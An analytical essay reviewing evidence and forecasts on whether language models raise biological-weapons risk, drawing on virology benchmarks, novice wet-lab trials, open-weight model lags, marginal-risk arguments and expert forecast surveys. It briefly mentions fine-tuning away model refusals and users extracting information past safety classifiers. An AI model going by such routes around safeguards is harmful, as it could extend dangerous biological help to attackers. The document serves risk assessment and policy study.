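The lag in biology could also be longer or shorter than the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Biology could differ partly because developers can remove biological material from a model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that this safeguard resists tampering better than trained refusals do.

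OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not cut in this way. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts, so this result does not show that careful filtering fails.

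The direct evidence from biology suggests that open-weight models were fairly close behind closed ones in 2025. The modified gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release, although it took OpenAI's own researchers to reach that level. More recently, Reflection AI gave 13 open models, including gpt-oss, a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, and SecureBio says that 31% is better than the median expert. The knowledge claim now applies to models that anyone can download, whether or not it did in 2024.

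Safeguards on closed models still help prevent misuse of abilities that open models lack. SecureBio comes close to calling these safeguards useless when it writes that they offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That is right for abilities open models already have, at least for attackers who can run them. But if open models take four months to catch up with closed ones, governments and companies have that time to prepare, for example by improving DNA screening or disease surveillance.

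### Reflection's trial of Beam

The newest evidence from a developer is in Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam, its first open-weight model. Most of the report's biological evidence is test scores, but Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people, which involved no laboratory work. It recruited 20 novices with no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, relying only on their assigned model, and an expert graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria.

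The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of ten Beam users and eight of ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI inferred a slight safety advantage for Beam, then wrote that, given the small sample and the outlier, it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That is a stronger claim than the design can support, because the trial had no internet-only group to measure uplift against. Writing *S* for a group's average score, the comparison between the two models is

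$$S_{\text{Kimi}} - S_{\text{Beam}} = (S_{\text{Kimi}} - S_{\text{internet}}) - (S_{\text{Beam}} - S_{\text{internet}})$$

The internet-only score cancels out of the comparison, so two models that both gave novices a great deal of help could differ by the same amount as two models that gave almost none.

The very low scores support Reflection AI's conclusion better than the comparison does. If nobody can score below zero, an average of 0.4 with Beam means that Beam raised the average score in this sample by at most 0.4 points. But small amounts of help may not show up on a task where almost everyone scores zero, and ten people are too few to reveal help that benefits only some users. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a useful plan, a group of ten would include no such novice about 35% of the time.

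The person who scored 56 matters more than Reflection AI's word "outlier" suggests, because a single capable attacker could cause great harm. That person may have been unusually resourceful, or Kimi K3 may have helped a great deal. An internet-only group would have helped show how often people score that high without a model.

Beam's users may also have scored lower because it refused more often, in which case fine-tuning away its refusals would remove its apparent advantage. On SecureBio's refusal test, Beam refused 64.6% of dangerous requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI's description of the trial does not mention removing the models' refusals, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The participants also knew less science than the "novice" described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Reflection AI acknowledges most of the trial's limits, including the small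 sample and the lack of laboratory work, and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Small steps from a rising baseline

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its framework means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. This reasoning comes from the 2024 argument about marginal risk. If Reflection AI withheld Beam, people could still use Kimi K3, but researchers and small companies would lose a useful model. This is a good argument when considering a single release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review of company policies by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls measuring marginal risk a generally sensible approach.

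The difficulty comes when every developer reasons this way, because each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If *Rₙ* is the risk after the *n*th release, the total increase is the sum of all the steps:

$$R_n - R_0 = (R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1})$$

Small advances in open-weight models can add up to a large one. OpenAI considered gpt-oss a small advance when it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Five advances of that size would add 15 to 25 points, which is comparable to o3's lead of about 22 points over virologists on the VCT.

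*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and asks developers to state whether they are comparing a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. During the 2024 dispute, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favored marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but had already warned that companies might behave recklessly because they expected their competitors to. Since then, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind has formally allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reject the practice for open models in particular, calling it a "slippery slope".

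Wallace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss added to existing technology, but wrote that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical even if no single release was a clear jump. OpenAI had at least compared gpt-oss with o3 and so, indirectly, with its own High threshold, which has a fixed baseline. Reflection AI's rating has no fixed baseline. Under its definition, a model could count as Limited even if an equally capable open model were already dangerous.

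Both readings can be correct, since one is about the effect of a single release and the other about the effect of many. But the marginal reading holds only if the comparison covers everything that matters to an attacker. Beam ranked in the middle of the 13 models on some biology tests and first, by less than a point, on the one about human pathogens, so its knowledge adds little to what was already public. However, Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing power of many similar models. A model that is equally capable but cheaper to run puts that ability within reach of more people, and test scores don't measure that.

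## Which side forecast the findings better?

By the end of 2025, there was evidence on three of the four claims, but nobody can yet judge the attack claim. The people who had warned of the risk were more accurate on the knowledge claim, and also on the threshold claim if it means only that developers would be unable to rule out the danger. The skeptics were more accurate on the novice claim, at least for the models of mid-2025.

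### The 2024 positions, claim by claim

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome and preferably a date. Many skeptics gave neither and asked for evidence instead. The table leaves out these requests because they can't turn out true or false, but it includes two skeptical arguments that imply a prediction.

| Claim | Prediction | Due | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Warners: models will supply steps missing from Google and textbooks | July 2025 to July 2026 | o3 outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT in April 2025 | Largely right, and slightly early |
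| Knowledge | Skeptics: models only repeat what a web search finds | No date | Novices scored 5.1% on VCT questions with the internet and 27.7% with models | Wrong for hard laboratory problems |
| Threshold | Warners: AI could have dangerous capabilities in biology in "as little as 1-3 years" | August 2025 to August 2027 | Anthropic could not rule the danger out in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its High level as a precaution in July | Right that developers would be unable to rule it out; no proof of the danger itself |
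| Novice | Warners: models will fill in all the missing pieces for many more people | July 2025 to July 2026 | 5.2% of novices finished the core laboratory tasks with models and 6.6% without | No support from mid-2025 models; no trial of later ones |
| Novice | Skeptics, by implication: novices will do about as badly with a chatbot as with a search engine | No date | The same trial | The better fit, though a moderate benefit remains possible |
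| Attack | Warners: large-scale attacks will come within reach of many more people | July 2025 to July 2026 | Only forecasts | Nobody can score it yet |

The verdict on the novice claim is generous to the skeptics, because few of them predicted what would happen if beginners used a chatbot in a laboratory, and it is easier to derive a prediction from an argument once the result is known. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), a skeptical paper, came fairly close to a prediction when it argued that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm. The trial fits that argument well. But the argument would also have been consistent with a trial in which models helped a great deal, because an attacker would still have had to get through the rest of the chain.

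The verdict on the threshold claim is generous to the warners, because Anthropic both made the forecast and decided whether its own models met the threshold. A forecaster deserves more credit for predicting what other people will find. Anthropic's decision could still be right. In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg considered the company "largely justified" in turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, although they thought the tests showed only that the risk was plausible.

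### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei's Senate testimony is the best-known forecast with a date attached, and it is easier to judge at the start of the period it covers than at the end. That period began in July 2025, while Active Site's trial was under way. The trial tested something close to what he had described, and the models did not fill in all the missing pieces.

When the window closed in July 2026, the newest models had outscored every virologist who had taken the VCT, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using them. Such trials lag behind model releases. Active Site published its results about six months after its last session, and companies had released newer models by then. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a co-author of the trial regretted that in-depth studies "often don't fit into commercial release cycles". Evidence about mid-2026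 models may therefore not arrive until those models are also out of date.

Amodei's forecast is also hard to refute because he did not put a number on his "substantial risk". If he meant 25%, he thought the danger probably would not appear by then, so its absence would not show he was wrong. The trial counts against him more heavily if he meant 75%. He was right that models would soon supply expert knowledge, and roughly right about when. There is no comparable evidence for his prediction that this knowledge would enable many more people to act.

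### A survey that asked about OpenAI's label

Other people put probabilities on the threshold claim. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model at High or above for CBRN before safeguards (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The median answer was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the question resolved as yes.

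An answer of 30% is only a mild miss, since events with that probability happen often. The miss is interesting because the respondents underrated the chance of an official warning, though their other views might lead one to expect them to overrate the danger. About three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030.

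Epoch AI says the forecasts were wrong mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seems to have met the standard for such help. Epoch AI's account goes further than the evidence from 2025, when OpenAI first applied the High label as a precaution. Respondents who doubted that models would give real uplift could therefore have been right about that and still forecast the question wrongly.

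Binksmith and colleagues also nearly left the question unresolved. In May 2025, they expected to mark it as ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its framework in April, and the new version tracked biological and chemical capability but no longer tracked radiological or nuclear capability.

### Matching a team of virologists

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

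One question in this winter survey asked when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median respondent did not expect it until after 2030. Virologists had worked alone on the original VCT, so there was no team score to compare with models. The institute and SecureBio then tested five teams and used the best team's score as the one a model had to beat. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 for a study of how a group of experts performs on the test.

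OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, matched the top team. Most respondents had expected that to take more than five years. They had also underestimated existing models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist a year earlier.

The team comparison addresses much of the objection that the VCT cut virologists off from their colleagues. The best of five teams is also harder to beat than an average team, but it is a less precise standard because the winning team was probably lucky as well as good. The comparison still relies on a written test.

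Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI's performance on tests before, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that in an earlier tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%.

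### What forecasters expected in the laboratory

The forecasts in a second survey by the institute erred in the opposite direction. In August 2025, Active Site asked the institute to collect forecasts of its laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the responses in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before they knew the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

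| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The 27% forecast was badly wrong. It implied that about 21 of the 77 people with models would finish, and only four did. If the true rate had been 27%, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials. The superforecasters' 16% was also too high, by more than chance is likely to explain. The evidence against the 12% forecast for the internet group is much weaker. That forecast implied about nine finishers, and five finished. A true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer about 9% of the time, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

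The trial did not refute the panel's view of how much models multiply success. The forecast ratio comes from dividing one median by the other:

$$\frac{27\%}{12\%} = 2.25$$

The trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes 2.25, though near the top. For example, the trial does not rule out true completion rates of 4% and 9%, which have the same ratio. In their summary for general readers, Active Site's researchers concluded that they had "some confidence there was not a large effect".

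The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, but their implied ratio of 1.33 is almost the same as the researchers' combined estimate of 1.32. This may be a coincidence, since there were only 17 virologists and the ratio of two medians need not be what any one of them believed. But they may have understood how little a chatbot would add and misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner, because people who have done a job for years often forget how long it took them to learn.

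Parry and colleagues are cautious about the differences between the groups. When they repeatedly resampled their data, the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three quarters of the samples, which suggests a real difference but falls well short of proving one. The superforecasters may also have done better partly because they tend to expect little change. That tendency would have helped them here, because almost nobody finished. In the earlier tournament, where AI improved quickly, the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

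The institute chose its panelists for their expertise or their forecasting record, so neither panel represents either camp, and the panels' errors don't count against the skeptics or those who warned of the risk. The panels do show what informed people expected at the time, and therefore how hard the findings were to forecast. Amodei, who said in 2023 that models would soon supply knowledge missing from textbooks, forecast better than the experts who, a year and a half later, still expected models to match a top team only after 2030. Skeptics who stressed hands-on skill did better than virologists who thought that three in ten novices would succeed using only the internet.

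After learning the results, the panel's median respondent expected 7% of people with models to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Most forecasters had lowered their earlier estimates. They may have lowered them too far, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had held participants back.

### An epidemic risk of 0.3% or 1.5%

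Both surveys also asked about epidemics, which is the closest anyone has come to quantifying the attack claim. In the winter survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The institute then asked about the risk in 2028 if tests in early 2026 showed that a model had matched the best team of virologists. The median rose to 1.5%.

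By the time the institute published this, o3 had already matched the team. TIME covered the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". That was not quite accurate, because the experts had answered a hypothetical question before the condition came true, and nobody had yet asked them whether they still held that view. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again.

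The panel for the laboratory trial provides an indirect check. Its members answered several months after o3 had matched the team, so they should have started near 1.5% if they agreed with the winter panel, but their median was 0.3%.

The comparison is imperfect because the panels and the questions differed. The 1.5% came from experts alone, while 30 of the 77 people in the trial survey were superforecasters, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. The trial survey asked about an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and it explicitly counted accidents as well as attacks. Counting costly outbreaks with fewer deaths should raise the estimate, so this difference makes the low figure harder to explain.

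The panels nearly agreed on another question. The winter experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The median in the trial survey was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded at the core tasks. These are different achievements, but the similar estimates suggest that the panels did not differ greatly over the danger from capable novices. They seem to have differed more over what a high test score means.

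The winter experts' answers are odd in this respect. They gave a slightly higher risk if a model did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus, although the second would surely be far more alarming. One explanation is that they took a high score as a sign of much broader progress. Suppose a single forecaster gave both of the median answers, and let *q* be the probability that a model matches the team by early 2026 and *r* the risk if none does. To be consistent, the forecaster's answers must satisfy

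$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

Since *r* cannot be negative, *q* can be at most 20%, though the medians of a group need not obey this rule exactly. The 1.5% figure therefore applies to a world that such a forecaster thought unlikely, in which AI had advanced much faster than expected. Part of the increase may come from other things the forecaster imagined about that world. When the score arrived in 2025 without clear evidence that novices could do more in a laboratory, a smaller increase would have been reasonable.

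The second panel lowered its estimate a little after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 reduced their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small compared with the disagreement in the original survey, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, which Parry and colleagues attribute to panelists seeing both the results and one another's forecasts. But only the results are evidence about biology, and people may move toward a group's answers whether or not the group is right.

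The forecasters gave such trials some weight. Their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of people using models finished, compared with 5% of people without them.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who also worked on Active Site's trial, tied his estimate to practical ability from the start. He considered epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups, and estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He put the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if models enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesize influenza and also helped attackers write satisfactory plans. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five superforecasters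 who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

There is no evidence that models have met Righetti's condition. The tasks in Active Site's trial were easier than synthesizing influenza, and the upper end of its confidence interval is close to a gain of ten percentage points. The condition that the winter panel linked to a fivefold increase was met in 2025, but Righetti's is the better guide to danger because it depends on what people can do with a model's advice.

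Experts were still hotly debating the size of the risk in August 2026, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). Waiting to see what happens will not settle the matter soon. A year without a large human-caused epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so each quiet year barely favors the lower figure. For the record to favor it by ten to one, the number of quiet years *n* would have to satisfy

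$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{n} = 10$$

which gives about 190 years. A single such epidemic would favor the higher figure by five to one, but investigators would still have to work out whether a person had caused it and whether a language model had helped.

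## How did those who had warned of the risk revise their claims?

Dario Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He was writing halfway through the 12-month period in which his 2023 Senate forecast fell due. He wrote that by mid-2025 language models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing such a weapon. This claim is more precise than what he told the Senate, but in some ways smaller.

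### "All the missing pieces" and "doubling or tripling"

In his spoken Senate testimony, which Fox News quoted, Amodei forecast that models would supply every step people lacked, so that many more people could carry out large-scale attacks. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) added the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" and said only that more people might gain the technical capability for such an attack.

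The written version is easier to defend. Companies put guardrails on their models in 2025, so a year without an attack is not evidence against it. A trial of models without safety classifiers, such as Active Site's, is still a fair test of that version, because it shows what models can help people do when those guardrails are absent.

| | July 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Many more actors | Someone with a science or engineering degree, but not in biology |
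| How much | Models fill in all the missing pieces | Success perhaps two or three times as likely in several areas |
| When | Within two to three years | Models are "likely now approaching" this point |
| Kind of help | Steps missing from Google and textbooks | Step-by-step guidance over weeks or months |
| What governments should do | Require safety tests before release | Start with transparency rules, then pass targeted laws as the evidence grows |

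The new figure is hard to check because Amodei did not say which measurements it came from. It resembles the uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial. If he meant that trial, "likelihood of success" is the wrong description because the ratio compared the scores of written plans. He may instead have relied on Anthropic's probabilistic model of real-world uplift, which depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot easily check.

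Active Site published its laboratory results the following month. The researchers' combined estimate of how much models multiply the success rate on a typical task like those in the trial had a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is compatible with a doubling but hard to reconcile with a tripling. But Amodei's figure covered "several relevant areas", and models may help more in some of those areas than in the laboratory work.

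Even a tripling is much less than filling in every missing piece. If models had tripled the 6.6% completion rate of Active Site's internet group, about four in five novices would still have failed. Amodei also said models were approaching the danger at a time when, by his 2023 forecast, they might already have reached it. The forecast still had six months to run, so his statement does not refute it, but he did not claim that it had come true.

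Besides the science graduate, Amodei's essay described two other people he worried about: a person of "average knowledge and ability" guided by a model, and a disturbed loner who gains the abilities of a virologist with a doctorate. Evidence about science graduates is of little use in assessing either case. Active Site's participants, who were mostly science undergraduates, had more relevant education than the loner would, and nearly all of them failed.

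He began asking for milder policies even though he thought the danger was closer. In 2023 he accepted that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". In 2026 he wrote that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone had yet, although he thought the time for a law aimed at bioweapons might come soon.

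### Would anyone try?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few people might want to make biological weapons, even if models could help them do it. He suggests that such weapons may put attackers off because they could infect the attacker and are hard to aim at particular victims. The work could also take months, and he doubts that most disturbed people have the patience.

The expected number of successful attacks depends on willingness as well as ability:

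$$\text{expected attacks} = N \times w \times p$$

*N* is the number of people who can get a model's help, *w* is the share of them who attempt an attack, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. "Doubling or tripling" refers to an increase in *p*. If only one person in a century would make an attempt, tripling *p* would still leave successful attacks extremely rare.

Amodei replies that motives can change, that ideologically motivated terrorists are often patient, and that a single attack could kill millions. He also argues that people have rarely had both the ability and the willingness to attack, because those skilled enough to release a plague usually have promising careers and a lot to lose. Models could give that ability to people with less to lose. This is a good argument for safeguards, but it does not show how large *w* is.

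He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up to a serious one across millions of people and several years. His 2023 testimony did not discuss willingness to attack in this way. The essay is therefore more cautious about attacks, but it keeps the claim that models provide knowledge people cannot get from a search.

Anthropic has some evidence about willingness from monitoring its users. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI models. If he is right, some people are willing, but state-sponsored developers are a different danger from the loner in Amodei's essay. A blocked attempt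 also does not show how much the model would have helped.

### From information to troubleshooting

Amodei wrote in 2026 that his concern was "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He worried that a model could act like technical support, guiding a user through a long process and helping whenever something went wrong. He added that people sometimes think they have defeated Anthropic's classifiers when they extract a single piece of information, although the classifiers are meant to stop this kind of extended help.

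Anthropic had made a similar argument four months earlier. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company wrote that, unlike a website, a sufficiently advanced model could act as a research assistant and help someone in real time when they get stuck.

This revision refines the knowledge claim, since Amodei was already talking in 2023 about steps that nobody could look up, and advice on a failed experiment is an example. It comes closer to replacing the novice claim. Researchers can test whether a model knows a missing fact by asking it, but testing whether it can guide a beginner through months of work requires a trial with people, because the outcome also depends on the beginner. Active Site's disappointing result therefore counts more against the newer version of the claim than the older one, although the trial lasted only eight weeks and Amodei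 was describing help that might last for months.

Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people followed fairly basic procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company cautiously took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people had suggested. Even if that is right, it does not support the argument that models are dangerous, because beginners who can manage with the internet alone have less need of a model.

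### OpenAI and a different standard of proof

OpenAI became more concerned but did not overturn its earlier finding. Its January 2024 study had found no statistically significant gain from GPT-4. In July 2025, the company began treating new models as having High capability in biology, as a precaution.

The models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI also changed the evidence it required before acting. In 2024, its researchers looked for a gain that would remain significant after a strict statistical correction. In 2025, the company acted without definitive evidence that a model could meaningfully help a novice. The later policy follows from the researchers' 2024 argument that, when a capability is dangerous, missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one.

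OpenAI's tests also changed, from written tasks for people to questions for models about laboratory errors and tacit knowledge. The newer tests are closer to the help a novice would need, but they test the model alone, without a person using it. OpenAI does not seem to have published a repeat of its 2024 experiment using a newer model, so nobody knows how much the small gains it measured then have grown.

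### RAND's second paper

RAND appears to have changed its position more sharply. Its January 2024 study found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. On December 31, 2025, it published the final version of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have falsely reassured people by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They had posted an earlier version in June.

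RAND's 2025 paper is less of a reversal of its 2024 study than it looks, because the two have no authors in common. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had also expressed concern before either study. Amodei noted in his written testimony that Matheny had mentioned similar worries to the Senate in March 2023.

Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can put much of the necessary guidance into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry from online sources to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic summary, they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude from this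 that models can already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

Breivik's case is weak evidence for that conclusion. He succeeded without a language model, which suggests that determined people can learn a great deal from the internet. That is why skeptics asked what a model adds. His is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded. Amodei cites a counterexample, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a member with university training in virology but failed in its attempts to make biological weapons.

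The conversations with models have the same weakness as the VCT, since the people asking the questions knew what to ask and no beginner tried to follow the answers. Seven weeks after RAND published the final paper, Active Site reported that almost no novices with newer models had finished its core tasks. However, the later reanalysis of that trial found that bad plans had stopped more people than bad technique, which supports the part of the argument that people overestimate the importance of hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey make a reasonable case that tacit knowledge is an unreliable defense, but to show that models increase the risk, they would also need to compare people with and without a model.

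### Responses to the laboratory trial

One of the trial's co-authors made the clearest downward revision, writing in a post for METR that the results suggested the current risk was "lower than most experts had thought" based on test scores alone. The co-author added that several people had lowered their estimates somewhat. The median estimate of the forecasters who had predicted the trial's outcome also fell slightly.

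The co-author warned that the trial might underestimate what models can do, since participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. But the trial established how well novices do without a model, which experts had disagreed about, so if a later trial found a gain of, for example, 15 percentage points, its implications would be easier to judge. Active Site called its result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and promised to repeat the study.

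When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, suggested that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By September, the company called the danger a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario and said that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It was also helping to pay for Active Site's trial, and said the results would be important to its assessment.

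Six days after the trial's results came out, Anthropic (2026) called the evidence from such research "ambiguous", especially because companies release more powerful models before the studies finish. It did not announce a lower estimate of the risk.

The point about newer models is true. According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out during the trial alone. Anthropic had used the same argument in September 2025 against an earlier experiment that found no significant benefit, but at that time its own planning trial had also shown a gain with a newer model. In February 2026 it had no new laboratory trial to replace Active Site's. If the release of a better model is enough to dismiss a result showing little benefit, no trial can ever lower the company's estimate of the risk.

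More frequent trials would help, and the METR co-author proposed running them about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The co-author thought skilled staff were a greater constraint than money, since a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year.

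In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models now passed most of the quick tests. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, and it now admitted that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". In October 2024 it had given governments eighteen months to act. When that period was nearly over, it could not say clearly whether the danger had arrived.

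Some of SecureBio's researchers responded by taking part in the reanalysis of the participants' notebooks, which found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had misled novices. This is a better response than pointing out that newer models exist, but it does not show that novices would succeed with them. Scale Labs, SecureBio's partner in the study of novices working on a computer, went much further, announcing that a model could sometimes stand in for years of biology study within hours. That study involved no laboratory work, so the claim goes well beyond its results.

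The Center for AI Safety does not seem to have published a response to the trial. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the 2025 commentary arguing that widely available virology skills would raise the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That argument depends on people being able to use a model's advice, so the trial directly challenges it.

Some of the concern has since moved from novices to experts. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. The METR co-author also wanted trials with experts, but warned that they would be much harder to run. AI help for specialists may well be the greater danger, but this claim is different from Amodei's 2023 warning about many more people gaining the ability to attack, and the evidence for it is also thin. In September 2026,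 the group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model was below CB-2. It noted that the expert evaluations behind the finding may have involved fewer than ten people, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons.

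## How did the skeptics revise their claims?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. He is a clear example of a skeptic who changed his position on regulation, but he did not give biology as the reason. Other researchers who had doubted the biological risk mostly kept their views, sometimes with new arguments. Amodei accuses the skeptics of retreating to a new objection once models' capabilities had disproved the old one.

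### Dean Ball and the two California bills

Ball began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text came out. In an interview recorded in September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said his opposition had softened as legislators amended the bill, and that by the end he was only "moderately opposed". He thought its liability provisions were premature, disliked its use of computing power to decide which models it covered, and was less confident than its supporters about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks.

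In September 2024, within about a month of the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was "well within sight". He also credited his change of mind to a better mutual understanding with the people behind SB 1047. He did not mention biology in this explanation. The biology findings of 2025 can't have started his change of mind, because o1-preview came out seven months before the VCT and eight months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, but they may have strengthened his support for SB 53.

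Biology may still have played an indirect part. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that reasoning models had made Ball think these risks might arrive reasonably soon, and Ball did not dispute it. Someone who expects models to surpass people at mathematics has some reason to expect progress in biology too.

Elsewhere in the interview, Ball said of catastrophic misuse, "Of course that's a real threat model, obviously," and made fun of the idea that a developer has no responsibility because the terrorist is liable for the pandemic. He generally thinks governments should react to problems rather than anticipate them, but on biosecurity he thinks they should prepare in advance.

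This is not obviously a reversal, because Ball's earlier doubts were about how much a model would help, not whether anyone might misuse one. By May 2024, he had published an article called "AI Biorisk: A Dose of Reality". According to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat, he suggested concentrating on the "physical constraints" on making a weapon, such as special equipment and experimentation. He thought AI could speed up this work, but that it was "far from clear that it can radically simplify the process".

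In 2025 he still wanted most defenses to be outside the model. He proposed that DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, and that governments watch for outbreaks, improve indoor air and prepare to make vaccines quickly. He had worked on federal rules for DNA suppliers during five months at the White House. But he also wanted developers to put safeguards on their models, monitor how people use them, and be able to contact law enforcement very quickly.

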